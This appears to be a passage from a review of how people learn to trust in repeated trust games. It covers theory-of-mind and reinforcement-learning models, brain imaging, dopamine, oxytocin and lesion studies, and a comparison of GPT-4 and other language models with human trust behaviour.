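The best-known case that people infer their partner's motives in the repeated game rests on an earlier version of this model. Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, fitted that version to 195 pairs. All the trustors were healthy, but in 55 pairs the trustee had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, which makes relationships unstable.

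The researchers grouped the possible transfers into five amounts, so a model that chose at random would have a log-likelihood of about −16.1 for ten choices. The theory-of-mind model averaged −11.92. It typically assigned a probability of about 30% to the amount the trustor sent, compared with 20% for guessing. The model was clearly better than guessing but left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

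Xiang and colleagues also fitted a reinforcement-learning model that included a dislike of inequality. It fit best when its learning rate was set so that it did not learn and chose every amount equally often. This is strong evidence against that particular model, but weaker evidence against learning from reward in general. A learner that begins with no preference among five amounts can try each only twice in ten rounds, whereas people come to the game with habits and expectations. A fairer comparison would use a model that begins with a typical human preference for certain amounts, or one that learns a single expected rate of return and applies it to every amount.

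The theory-of-mind model classified 102 trustors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Level 0 trustors sent little throughout. The others started with large transfers and earned significantly more. Level 2 trustors reduced their transfers towards the end, when there was less future cooperation to protect.

However, these levels may not be stable traits of the trustors. Trustors paired with patients tended to have lower estimated levels than those paired with healthy strangers, but so did trustors paired with healthy people of lower socio-economic status. The researchers inferred each person's depth of thought from ten choices with one partner, so the estimate partly reflects how that partner played.

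Xiang and colleagues scanned the trustors' brains during the game. In level 0 trustors, the striatum, a region that responds to reward prediction errors, was more active the further the return was from what the trustor expected. The researchers did not find this response in level 1 or level 2 trustors. In level 2 trustors, part of the striatum responded instead to a second kind of error, the difference between what the trustor sent and what she thought the trustee expected her to send. Level 2 trustors also showed more activity than level 0 trustors in the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in reasoning about beliefs, although this cluster was only seven voxels.

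Xiang and colleagues concluded that less sophisticated trustors mainly reacted to their partner's actions, while more sophisticated ones tried to influence the partner's beliefs.

### How later versions changed the picture

Hula and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that Xiang and colleagues' model had fixed the beliefs of level 0 trustors, so these players never learned anything about their partner. With learning restored and the other settings unchanged, the model would have fitted the trustors worse than random choice.

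This makes the brain results harder to interpret. Level 0 trustors were the ones whose striatum responded to unexpected returns, supposedly because they used these prediction errors to adjust their behaviour. Yet the model that classified them assumed they did not learn. Hula and colleagues also proved that in this game a level 1 trustor should behave exactly like a level 0 trustor who learns. The 2012 division between these levels may therefore reflect whether people responded to their partner rather than how deeply they reasoned.

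Despite these problems, Hula and colleagues kept the theory-of-mind approach and revised the model. They let level 0 trustors learn, made choices more random and allowed players to plan up to seven rounds ahead, using a search method that samples possible futures. The revised model fitted trustors slightly better than the original. It also fitted trustees better than chance, which the original had not done reliably.

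Their simulations show why planning matters. A mostly selfish trustee who planned far ahead returned generous amounts at first, and a level 0 trustor believed until near the end that he was a guilty type. A level 2 trustor who planned equally far ahead was more cautious. But when she planned only two rounds ahead, the same trustee exploited her for almost the whole game, even though she could in principle understand his strategy.

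Hula and colleagues tried to recover known parameters from simulated games, and they recovered guilt very reliably. They sometimes mistook a trustor who planned far ahead for one who did not, mostly when the trustee was impulsive, because planning gave the trustor no advantage with such a partner.

*A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* added two features to the earlier model to explain behavior it did not reproduce. A form of risk aversion explains why some trustors always held back part of their money, and irritation explains why cooperation sometimes collapsed after one poor return. When a partner does worse than expected, the irritated player becomes more likely to stop planning, ignore what she has learned about him and act selfishly. Better returns than expected gradually undo this effect.

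The table compares the versions on the trustors' ten choices. The last column gives the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model assigned to the amount a trustor sent. The last three rows come from a smaller set of 93 pairs.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −16.1 | 20% |
| Xiang and colleagues | −11.9 | 30% |
| Hula and colleagues | −11.7 | 31% |
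| Theory-of-mind model before the additions | −13.0 | 27% |
| With risk aversion | −9.7 | 38% |
| With risk aversion and irritation | −8.4 | 43% |

Risk aversion clearly improved the fit, though some of the gain may have come from fitting the randomness of each person's choices at the same time. The statistical case for irritation is weaker. It added two parameters, and the researchers used a criterion with a penalty of less than half a point for each. Under the AIC, the total penalty would have been 4 points, more than the improvement of about 2.6 among trustors. The final model has seven parameters for ten choices, which the researchers call "uncomfortable", although they report that they could generally recover the parameters from simulated data.

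Simulated games give stronger evidence for including irritation in the model than the fit to people's choices does. In one real game, the trustor sent nothing after each of two poor returns. The earlier model reproduced these two refusals in 11% and 13.5% of simulated games, while the model with irritation reproduced them in 43% and 53%.

In the model, any return lower than the player expected causes irritation, which changes her behaviour by more than her revised forecast would justify. This resembles a response to betrayal, but a slot machine that paid out less than expected would irritate the simulated player just as much as a person who chose to keep the money. The model therefore cannot show whether people react specifically to being let down by someone.

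### What 68 studies have in common

Duncan and colleagues combined 68 studies of the repeated game, with 8,285 participants. They measured learning as the change, in standard deviations, in what a trustor sent from the first round to the last. By far the strongest influence was the share of the multiplied money that the trustee returned, with a coefficient of about 3.0. That is the predicted difference in learning between a trustee who returns everything and one who returns nothing. For trustees who return 50% and 20%, the predicted difference is about 0.9 standard deviations.

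A related analysis in the same paper implies that trustors with no prior information keep their transfers steady when the trustee returns about 42% of what he receives. With a multiplier of 3, they would break even at 33%. People therefore seem to send less over time to some partners who are still profitable, including one who returns the one-shot average of 37%. An earnings-maximising learner would send that partner everything. The estimate is rough because the studies used different multipliers and procedures, but it gives another way to compare artificial learners with people.

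Among the other features in the main model, only the type of trustee had a statistically significant effect. Transfers increased less, or fell more, when the trustee was a live human player instead of a program. Duncan and colleagues attribute this to the final rounds, when trustors often send less because there is no future cooperation to protect. Their measure would count such a drop as learning to trust less, even if the trustor's opinion of her partner had not changed. They found no significant effect of the number of rounds, age, gender or real payment.

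In some studies, when trustors had already heard or seen something bad about a partner's character, the partner's actual returns influenced them only about a third as much. Whether the partner belonged to their own social group made no clear difference. Only three studies examined social closeness, too few to support a conclusion.

The combined results are limited because Duncan and colleagues could obtain the data they needed from only 56% of the eligible articles. One of their tests also indicated possible publication bias, and their last search was in November 2021.

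They also found that studies using reinforcement-learning models reached different conclusions about how people learn. Besides the interaction that Chang and colleagues reported, other studies found that people learned more from evidence that confirmed their beliefs or from good outcomes. Li and colleagues instead found higher learning rates after losses. People may learn differently in different versions of the game. The estimates may also differ because the models do, since a learning rate can include the effects of anything a model omits, such as forgiveness or a wish to be fair.

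### Fixed and responsive partners

Part of the disagreement between the two kinds of model may come from the partners that researchers use. When a trustee's return rate is fixed, the trustor gains nothing by considering what the trustee thinks of her. She only needs to estimate the return rate, which a simple error-driven model can do.

Large early transfers can lead a responsive partner to return more later. If the partner is trying to win the trustor's confidence before exploiting it, his early returns are a poor guide to his later ones. A trustor who understands this can do better than one who tracks only the partner's average return.

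The studies are consistent with this explanation, but none tests it directly. Li and colleagues used programmed trustees and compared only learning models. Xiang and colleagues used live trustees and compared learning models with theory-of-mind models, but their learning model was weak. A better experiment would have the same people play with both fixed and responsive partners, and fit strong versions of both kinds of model to all their choices.

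Even if a simple learning model best fit the choices made with the fixed partners, people might still have been thinking about their partner's motives. Li and colleagues told their participants that the trustees were human. Someone who concludes that her partner is a fickle person who repays half the time may send the same amounts as someone who has only counted the repayments. To distinguish these two ways of thinking, researchers need situations in which the models predict different choices, such as an announcement that the trustee's incentives have changed.

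The end of the game also seems to be such a situation. Level 2 trustors reduced their transfers as the last round approached, but a learner that tracks only past returns has no reason to do so until the returns get worse. However, Duggins and colleagues trained agents that could observe the round number, and many learned to keep everything in the last round when they played as trustee. They learned this over hundreds of games, while Xiang and colleagues' trustors changed their behaviour within a single ten-round game. The speed of the change is therefore better evidence of reasoning about the partner than the change itself.

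An artificial learner can match people's choices with a fixed partner by estimating one probability, so this is an easy test. Matching their choices with responsive partners, within the same few rounds, would be more informative. Researchers could also fit both kinds of model to the program's own choices, as they do with people. If the theory-of-mind model fit better, that would suggest the program predicts how its partner thinks, though a program trained on many similar games might have learned to make the same choices without predicting this.

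Such a result would not show that the program cares about its partner. In the theory-of-mind model, guilt and depth of thought are separate parameters, so a player can have a lot of one and little of the other. In Hula and colleagues' simulations, the trustee that planned far ahead was able to deceive the trustors because it could predict how they would interpret its generosity.

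## Brain imaging, drug and lesion studies of trust

If people learn whom to trust through reward prediction errors, signals that behave like those errors should appear in their brains while they play. Brain scans do show such signals, mainly in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in movement and in learning from reward. However, similar signals appear when people win money from a machine, so they cannot by themselves show that trust in a person is learned from reward. Some other regions respond differently to people and machines. Drug and lesion studies test whether changing the brain changes what trustors do.

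### From a fitted model to a brain signal

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen levels, which change a few seconds after nearby neurons become active. In model-based imaging, researchers fit a learning model to a person's choices and use it to calculate a prediction error for every round. They then search the scans for brain areas where the signal rises and falls with those errors.

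In Fareri, Chang and Delgado's *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry*, the trustor had $1 in each round, which she could keep or share. If she shared it, her partner received $3 and either returned $1.50 or kept everything. Participants played 24 rounds with each of three fictional partners and 24 rounds of a lottery with the same stakes. The partners and the lottery all paid out about half the time. The model started with an expectation of 0.5 and had average learning rates of 0.60 after gains and 0.06 after losses. Three rounds at those rates might go as follows.

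| Round | Partner's choice | Expectation before | Prediction error | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shares | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | keeps | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | shares | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.90 |

The trustor receives $1.50 in both the first and the third round, but the first payment is twice as surprising. A region that follows the prediction error should therefore respond about twice as strongly to the first payment as to the third. The researchers adjust the series of errors for the delay in blood flow and estimate how closely the signal at each point in the brain follows the adjusted series. They then check whether the relation holds across participants. A scan contains many thousands of points, and some will match by chance, so the statistical threshold has to be strict.

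Fareri, Chang and Delgado recruited 25 people and analysed data from 18 of them. The prediction errors correlated with the signal in the ventral (lower) striatum, the putamen (another part of the striatum) and the anterior cingulate cortex (at the front of the brain near the midline). The learning model also fitted people's choices better than a model that always expected a 50% chance of repayment.

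Prediction errors are hard to separate from payments. In the table, their correlation with whether the trustor was repaid is 0.98, so a region that responded only to receiving money would also appear to track the errors. A stricter test examines the two parts of the error separately, checking whether the signal rises with what the trustor received and, for the same payment, falls with what she expected.

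### A signal that moved earlier

In the best-known imaging study of the repeated game, *Getting to Know You* (2005), King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues scanned both players at once. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Scientists Identify Brain Regions Involved in Trust* (2005), 48 people played in anonymous pairs, with one partner in California and the other in Texas. Each pair played ten rounds.

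The main signal was in the trustee's caudate, part of the striatum. Activity there predicted how generously the trustee would share that round's profit, according to the British Psychological Society's summary. In early rounds, this activity came after the trustee had seen the trustor's transfer. As the players got to know each other, it began to appear before the transfer. *Getting to Know You* reports a total shift of 14 seconds.

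A similar shift occurs in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. These neurons first respond to an unexpected reward, but after learning they respond to the earliest sign that a reward is coming. The resemblance suggests that the trustee had learned to predict the trustor's generosity. It does not show how he learned this, because a trustee who had worked out his partner's motives by reasoning would also expect the money before he saw it.

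The trustee's choice reflects trustworthiness, not trust, so the signal that King-Casas and colleagues called an "intention to trust" is less direct evidence about trustors than the phrase suggests.

### What people already believe about a partner

In *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward* (Delgado, Frank and Phelps, 2005), participants read short biographies of three fictional partners before choosing whether to trust them. One partner seemed morally admirable, one bad and one neutral. All three repaid half the time, yet participants kept taking more risks with the "good" partner. Activity in the caudate differed clearly between repayment and non-repayment for the neutral partner, only weakly for the bad one and not at all for the good one.

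A purely model-free learner could not use the biographies, and the effect of a higher starting expectation would soon fade. To reproduce the result, a learner would have to give less weight to outcomes when it already had a prior belief about the partner's character. Such a learner could still use prediction errors, but something besides past rewards would determine their weight.

*Neurobehavioral Mechanisms Supporting Trust and Reciprocity* (Fareri, 2019) describes similar evidence from Fouragnan and colleagues, who found no prediction error signal in the striatum when participants had received information about a partner beforehand.

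Impressions that people formed for themselves had a weaker effect. In a study by Fareri, Chang and Delgado, participants played a ball-tossing game with a kind, an unkind and a neutral partner, and later trusted the unkind one less often. But the caudate responded more to good outcomes than to bad ones with all three partners, and the researchers found no significant difference between partners in the size of this gap. With only 18 participants, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

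The fitted learning rates suggest that first impressions still affected learning. Repayment changed expectations most when it came from the partner who had been kind (the average learning rate was 0.68, against 0.48 for the unkind partner). Losses had the largest effect when they came from the unkind partner. Most of these results were only just significant, and Fareri, Chang and Delgado used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the predicted direction.

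### Activity while people decide

Most of these results concern what happens when a player sees the other's choice. Wardle, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013), in *The Caudate Signals Bad Reputation during Trust Decisions*, instead studied the moment when trustors decide. Their 29 participants played with three fictional partners who repaid 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Participants knew the partners differed in this way but had to find out which was which. On average, they treated the three differently by the sixth round with each.

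The caudate was more active when participants faced the 50% and 25% partners than when they faced the 75% partner. If caudate activity simply reflected how much money the trustor expected, it would have been highest with the 75% partner. Wardle and colleagues suggest that the caudate signals a bad or risky partner. The more strongly a participant's left caudate responded to the 50% partner relative to the 75% partner, the less the participant tended to trust the 50% partner (a correlation of −0.48, after the researchers removed one outlier).

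The payoffs allow a less social explanation. Keeping the money gave the trustor 10 units, while investing it brought 20 units or nothing. Investing was therefore worth 15 units on average with the best partner, 10 with the middle one and 5 with the worst. Since the trustor could always keep the money, the most she could expect on average was 15 units with the best partner and 10 with either of the others. The caudate also responded similarly to the two less reliable partners, so it may have been responding to poor prospects in general. Testing a machine with the same three repayment rates would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment included a computer that repaid half the time, but Wardle and colleagues left it out of this analysis because participants knew its odds from the start.

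Wardle and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the same participants that also fits poorly with a simple prediction error account. When participants saw the outcome, the ventral striatum responded most strongly to repayment by the 75% partner. Once a trustor has learned the rates, repayment by that partner produces an error of only 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the partner who rarely repays. If the ventral striatum tracked this error, it should have responded most to repayment by the unreliable partner. Repayment by a partner with a good reputation may have had extra value, or participants may have learned the rates too slowly for the difference in surprise to matter.

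People may also change how they decide whether to trust someone as they get to know them. In a 2007 experiment, Krueger and colleagues scanned pairs of same-sex strangers while they repeatedly played a trust game, alternating roles. The first player could end the round with a small, equal payoff for both or trust the second player, who could then reciprocate or take everything. In a control game, players chose between amounts of money without affecting each other.

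The researchers distinguished conditional trust, in which a player assumes that the partner is self-interested and keeps weighing the risks, from unconditional trust, in which she assumes that the partner is trustworthy. The paracingulate cortex, a region involved in inferring intentions, was active while players were building trust. Conditional trust was associated with a midbrain area that evaluates rewards, and unconditional trust with the septal area, which is involved in social attachment. If this interpretation is right, only conditional trust looks much like ordinary learning from reward. But the interpretation depends heavily on what these regions do in other experiments.

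### Age, loneliness and a changing learning rate

A more recent study, *Age and loneliness relate to reduced trust learning and alterations in amygdala function* (Sladky, Riva and Lamm, 2026), used a model in which the learning rate changes from round to round. It compared 52 people aged 64 to 84 with 62 people aged 20 to 33, all selected for high or low scores on a loneliness questionnaire. Each participant met two actors posing as trustees, then played 20 rounds with each. A program set the repayments so that one trustee returned at least what the participant had sent and the other returned no more than that.

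The model represents a trustor's belief about each trustee as a bell curve. The centre of the curve is her estimate of how trustworthy he is, and its width is her uncertainty. The more uncertain she is, the more she learns from a surprise. In a simple model of this kind,

learning rate = uncertainty of belief / (uncertainty of belief + noise in the trustee's behaviour),

where both quantities are variances. If both are 4, the learning rate is 0.5. If experience reduces the uncertainty to 1, the rate drops to 0.2. Sladky and colleagues' model adds a parameter called belief volatility, which is higher if the trustor thinks the trustee might change. High volatility keeps her uncertain, so she continues to learn from new evidence. This model fitted choices better than simpler alternatives, including ones with a fixed learning rate. It is still a model of learning about returns, and it includes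 nothing about why a trustee repays.

Older participants sent less in the first round (5.17 of their 10 points, compared with 6.43 for younger participants) and distinguished less between the two trustees. Estimated learning rates were lowest among lonely older people. Among people who were not lonely, older and younger participants learned at about the same rate.

The scans focused on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and in learning about threats and rewards. It was less active in older participants when they saw the trustee's face before deciding, but more active when they saw what he had returned. Greater activity in its basolateral part when they saw the return was associated with a lower learning rate. In older participants, especially lonely ones, the basolateral amygdala was also less closely coupled with midbrain areas that produce dopamine.

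The model probably exaggerated the difference in initial trust between age groups. In the model, age accounted for about 97% of the variation in initial trust that loneliness did not explain, but the difference in actual first transfers was much more modest. The method estimates individuals and groups together, which pulls each person's value towards the group average and probably made people of the same age look more alike than they were. It could have distorted the learning rates in the same way.

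Some of the loneliness results also depended on dividing participants into two groups. When Sladky and colleagues used the full range of loneliness scores instead, several interactions between age and loneliness were no longer significant, including one in the midbrain. The researchers did not measure dopamine directly. They also did not give participants a non-social learning task, so older people might be slower to learn from any uncertain reward, not just a social one.

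### From a brain region to a mental state

Reverse inference means inferring what someone is thinking or feeling from which brain region is active. It is reliable only if the region rarely responds in other circumstances. Suppose the striatum responds in 90% of experiments on learning to trust and in 60% of experiments on other kinds of reward. If the two types of experiment were equally common, a striatal response would raise the probability that the participants were learning to trust from 50% to only 60%.

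The striatum responds in many situations. Báez-Mendoza and Schultz (2013), in *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, call it a "general-purpose" region that combines social information with its better-known functions. Some of its neurons are active before a movement, others when an animal expects or receives a reward, and others when a particular action has led to a reward. In people, it responds when they give to charity, look at a romantic partner or watch someone else succeed. *How social cognition can inform social decision making* reports that being called trustworthy activates it in much the same way as receiving money. Fairley, Vyrastekova and colleagues (2019), in *Subjective Beliefs About Trust and Reciprocity Activate an Expected Reward Signal*, note that its ventral part responds in both lotteries and repeated trust games.

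Fareri, Chang and Delgado also found, within one experiment, that the caudate responded more to good outcomes than to bad ones both in the lottery and with the three partners. If this response were enough for trust, participants would also have trusted the lottery.

Prediction errors in the striatum also don't by themselves show that trust is reinforcement learning, because any player who makes predictions can be surprised, including one who reasons about the other player's mind. *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* tested a model in which a player weighs whether an opponent's intentions are cooperative or competitive. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked both how much more reliable the cooperative prediction was than the competitive one and the prediction error when the outcome appeared. Xiang and colleagues similarly found a striatal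 response to errors about what the partner expected, in the trustors their model classified as most sophisticated.

A prediction error in the striatum therefore fits both kinds of model. Researchers could distinguish them only in rounds where the models predict different errors. Announcing a change in the trustee's incentives would work here too, because a trustor who learned only from past returns would be as surprised by the next repayment as if there had been no announcement.

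### Human partners and machines

Comparing a human partner with a machine removes some of this ambiguity. In the first fMRI study of the trust game, by McCabe and colleagues, participants played either with a person or with a computer that made random choices at fixed odds. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that, among players who consistently cooperated, the medial prefrontal cortex was more active with the human partner. This region, behind the forehead, is part of a network that people use to think about other minds. Tomlin, Kayali and colleagues (2006), in *Agent-Specific Responses in the Cingulate Cortex During Economic Exchanges*, found responses in the cingulate cortex that distinguished a player's own choices from the partner's and did not occur with computer partners.

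Two groups can show similar levels of trust despite differences in brain activity. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* describes a study in which people with generalised social anxiety disorder cooperated with a cooperative trustee about as readily as healthy participants did. In the healthy participants, a network of social brain regions was more active with human partners than with computer partners. In the patients, this network was less extensive and did not include the medial prefrontal cortex.

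Relationships also affect trust. Fareri and colleagues (2015) had 26 participants play with a close friend, a stranger and a computer. All three repaid at the same rate, but participants invested most often with the friend. According to Fareri's review, the choices were better explained by participants valuing repayment from a friend beyond the money than by their starting out with more confidence in the friend. Activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex followed this added social value. A reinforcement learning model can still fit the result if the reward includes more than money, but the learner then needs to represent who its partner is and how close they are. Simulated agents rewarded only for their own earnings do not do this.

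Betrayal is a more specific test, since a machine cannot betray anyone. Aimone and colleagues (2014) compared decisions to trust a person with similar decisions where a computer set the return. The anterior insula, a region that responds to unpleasant and otherwise important events, was more active when a person could betray the trustor. This fits the idea that people who demand better odds to trust a person than to rely on chance do so because they anticipate how betrayal would feel.

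Researchers have also combined many imaging studies in coordinate-based meta-analyses, which test whether the locations of reported brain activity cluster more than expected by chance. According to *The Critical Role of the Right Dorsal and Ventral Anterior Insula*, these analyses suggest that the right anterior insula may detect broken norms. But this finding comes from both the trust game and the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. An unfair offer is not a betrayal, since the person who receives it has not trusted anyone. The insula also helps detect important events in many other situations.

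*Betrayal and unfairness are linked through insula-valuation network dynamics* (Stanley, Dwamena and colleagues, 2026) compared the two games in the same 132 adults. Betrayal and unfair offers activated overlapping parts of the left anterior insula. People who responded strongly to one did not tend to respond strongly to the other, so the overlap may not reflect a single sensitivity. However, people whose insula responded more to betrayal by a person than to a comparable non-social loss showed weaker coupling between the insula and a region involved in valuation when they judged fairness.

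These comparisons are better evidence than the striatal signals that something is specific to trusting people. They are not conclusive, because a human partner differs from a computer in more ways than being able to betray. A person can also benefit from the money and may form an opinion of the trustor. To isolate betrayal, an experiment would have to give the money to a person in both conditions and change only the source of the decision, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's did.

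### Drugs that affect dopamine

Imaging shows which signals accompany a choice. If dopamine carries the prediction errors from which people learn to trust, changing its level should also change what they learn. Rățală, Fallon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Catecholaminergic modulation of trust decisions* using methylphenidate (Ritalin), which raises levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two related chemicals called catecholamines. Twenty-four students played the trust game twice, once after the drug and once after a placebo, without knowing which they had taken.

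Participants played with four supposedly human partners and two slot machines in each session. Other people had rated two of the partners' faces as trustworthy and two as untrustworthy. Half of the partners of each type repaid about 75% of the time and half about 25%. The participant had 10 euros, the researchers quadrupled whatever she sent, and a partner who repaid returned half of the quadrupled amount. Each euro sent therefore brought back an average of €1.50 from a reliable partner and €0.50 from an unreliable one. The table shows how much participants sent on average.

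| Partner | Repayment rate | Placebo | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy-looking face | 75% | €6.50 | €6.74 |
| Untrustworthy-looking face | 75% | €6.51 | €6.16 |
| Slot machine | 75% | €5.03 | €4.73 |
| Trustworthy-looking face | 25% | €3.00 | €2.69 |
| Untrustworthy-looking face | 25% | €3.29 | €2.58 |
| Slot machine | 25% | €2.79 | €3.12 |

The drug had no overall effect on transfers, and it did not change how well participants distinguished reliable partners from unreliable ones. Its one clear effect was to reduce transfers to unreliable partners with untrustworthy faces. Rățală and colleagues suggest that it strengthened confirmation bias, so that bad experiences counted for more when they agreed with a bad first impression. If so, the drug should also have raised transfers to reliable partners with trustworthy faces, but the small increase was not significant.

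Transfers to unreliable partners with trustworthy faces also fell, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two kinds of face, which weakens the claim that the effect was limited to untrustworthy faces. The evidence for a difference between faces and slot machines was stronger. Even so, the study was small, and participants began the game about three hours after taking the drug, when its level in the blood was past its peak. The study gives little support to the idea that more dopamine speeds up learning about trust, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

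Participants given a placebo sent about €1.50 more to a reliable face than to a slot machine that repaid just as often. They also sent less to slot machines in the first round, before they had learned anything about the odds. As in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiments, people were more willing to take a risk on a person than on a machine. Some of the difference may arise because most people expect to lose money on slot machines.

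A different drug did seem to affect learning. Sladky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mikus and colleagues (2023) with 78 men, some of whom took sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. The researchers thought this left more dopamine to act on another type. Men who took sulpiride had higher belief volatility and gave more weight to prediction errors than those who took a placebo. This is better evidence that dopamine affects how people update their beliefs about a trustee. But sulpiride might also change how people learn about slot machines, so a non-social version of the task is again the important control.

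### Oxytocin

Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) gave men a nasal spray containing either a placebo or oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social attachment. Those who received oxytocin sent more money in the trust game, but not when a random device determined the return. Oxytocin therefore seemed to increase trust in people specifically, rather than general willingness to take risks. For some years this was the most striking causal evidence on trust, but the result did not hold up.

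Nave and colleagues (2015) reviewed the attempts to repeat the experiment and found that the combined effect was not reliably different from zero. A defender of the original result could object that most of these attempts changed the procedure, in particular by leaving out the brief contact that Kosfeld and colleagues' participants had with one another before playing.

Declerck and colleagues (2020) addressed this objection in a registered replication, with methods and analysis set out in advance. Their sample was several times larger than the original study's. Oxytocin did not increase transfers in the condition that included the brief contact. In the condition without contact, an exploratory analysis suggested that oxytocin might increase trust among people who were not very trusting to begin with, but the researchers said this needed confirmation.

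Oxytocin may still affect trust in some people or settings, but there is no good evidence that it generally makes people more willing to trust strangers. The original finding should therefore not count as an established biological difference between human trust and the behaviour of artificial agents.

### Damage to the amygdala

Studies of brain damage can show whether a region is necessary for an ability, which scans of healthy people cannot. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that people with damage to the amygdala are worse at recognising which faces others find untrustworthy. This does not necessarily mean they are worse at judging whom to trust, because although healthy people largely agree about which faces look untrustworthy, there is no evidence that they are right, according to the review.

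Learning from a partner's behaviour is more relevant. Sladky and colleagues based their trust game on a study of people with amygdala damage by Rosenberger and colleagues (2019), which they cite as evidence that the amygdala is crucial for learning whom to trust. Their own scans of healthy people are consistent with this, since amygdala activity before a decision was associated with better learning in younger participants.

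Lesion studies support a causal role for the amygdala more directly than correlations with brain activity do. But damage confined to the amygdala is rare, so these studies usually have very few participants. They also do not establish what the amygdala contributes. It might help a trustor judge a trustee's intentions, or help her use prediction errors of any kind. If people with the same damage learned normally from slot machines, that would favour the first explanation.

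### Comparing a trained agent with a brain

No published study appears to have compared the internal variables of an artificial agent trained on the trust game with brain recordings from people playing it. Imaging studies instead use models whose parameters researchers fit to the choices of the people in the scanner. A match between such a model and a brain signal is weak evidence that the values learned by trained agents, such as those of Zheng and colleagues, would also match that signal.

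To compare agents and people directly, researchers could show a trained agent the rounds that a person had played, record its expectations and prediction errors, and test whether these predicted the person's brain activity better than a simple fitted model did. With a neural network like Wu and colleagues', some combination of its many internal values would probably match almost any signal, so researchers would need to find the match in one group of people and test it in another.

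The comparison should include a lottery with the same odds. An agent that stores only repayment counts might predict activity in the striatum quite well, but it could not predict that the insula or the medial prefrontal cortex would respond differently to a person than to a machine with the same record.

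## Language models playing the trust game

The trustors in the earlier simulations started with no knowledge of people and learned from their payoffs to send money. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before its first round, including stories of betrayal, advice about lending money to relatives, and economists' papers on the trust game itself. In most experiments the model plays only once, so it has no payoffs to learn from.

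A language model that sends half its money may be imitating what people do in such situations, or what they write about them. Its resemblance to people is therefore weaker evidence than that of Wu and colleagues' networks, which learned without any human data.

### Six games and 53 personas

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in six games. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4 and two families of open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have built on the study's design.

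GPT-4 wrote 53 personas, each a short description of a fictional person's name, age, job and background. The researchers gave each model a persona, told it to forget that it was an AI, and described one of the games. The model had to write out its beliefs, desires and intentions before it named an amount.

The first two games were the trust game and Cox's version, in which the other player cannot return anything. The next two came from Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, in which either a trustee or chance decides the outcome of the same risky choice. The fifth game offered a 46% chance of winning, either by trusting another player or by taking a gamble. The sixth was the trust game repeated over several rounds with the same partner.

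Xie and colleagues counted a model as showing trust behaviour if it sent some money, but no more than it had, and its written reasoning explained the amount. Most of the models met this definition, but a player acting out of generosity rather than trust would also meet it. In one of their examples, a GPT-4 persona gave all 10 dollars and wrote that it trusted the other player, but also that it wanted to "add what I can to someone else's life".

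They also asked whether this behaviour resembled human trust. They introduced the term "behavioural alignment" to mean that the same factors influence models and people in similar ways, and that their behaviour changes similarly over time. This is a stricter standard than sending similar amounts on average. The three factors they examined were the hope of a return, the size of the risk, and a preference for relying on people rather than chance. They concluded that GPT-4 showed high behavioural alignment and that smaller models showed less.

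| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent in the trust game | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Average sent when nothing could be returned | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Trusted another player at 46% odds | 54% | 72% |
| Took a gamble at 46% odds | 29% | 21% |

### GPT-4's response to the chance of a return

When the recipient could not return any money, people sent 39% less and GPT-4 sent 9% less. Cox's method of subtraction attributes only about 60 cents of GPT-4's $6.90 to the expectation of a return. Xie and colleagues nevertheless described this as human-like anticipation of reciprocity, because the difference was statistically significant. The p-value was 0.05 in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.10.

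Finding that the drop differs from zero in both humans and GPT-4 also does not show that the two drops are similar. To claim alignment on this factor, the researchers would have needed to compare them directly.

The human figure is uncertain because Cox's two experiments gave very different results. GPT-4 could therefore be closer to people than the table suggests, but this uncertainty is a reason to withhold judgement rather than claim "high" alignment.

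The instructions may also have reduced GPT-4's response. The prompt for the second game left out the sentence about returning money but did not rule out a return. A model that recognised the trust game might have played as if the usual second step would follow.

The prompts also differed from Cox's experiment in that they mentioned only the trustor's $10, whereas Cox gave both players $10. A persona might have assumed that the other player had nothing and wanted to share, but sending $2.50 would have left both players with $7.50. GPT-4 sent $6.30, which left it with $3.70 and gave the other player $18.90, so a dislike of inequality explains less than half of what it sent.

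### People and chance as sources of risk

Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants stated a minimum acceptable probability. Xie and colleagues found it hard to get models to do this, so they offered each persona probabilities from 0.1 to 1.0 and counted how many chose to trust. The share of personas that trusted rose with the probability for GPT-4 and some other models, and GPT-4's curve was closest to the human one.

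Any player that wants more money would do roughly the same, refusing at a probability of 0.1 and accepting at 0.9. Xie and colleagues' conclusion about risk concerns only the rise in trust as the probability improves, so it does not show that GPT-4 shares people's betrayal aversion.

The 46% bet is more informative. A player could keep $5 or take a 46% chance of winning $10, which was worth $4.60 on average, so a player that cared only about its own money would have kept the $5 whether the outcome depended on another player or on a gamble. GPT-4 was much more willing to take the chance when it depended on another player, as were people in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's study. GPT-4's preference was about twice as strong as theirs.

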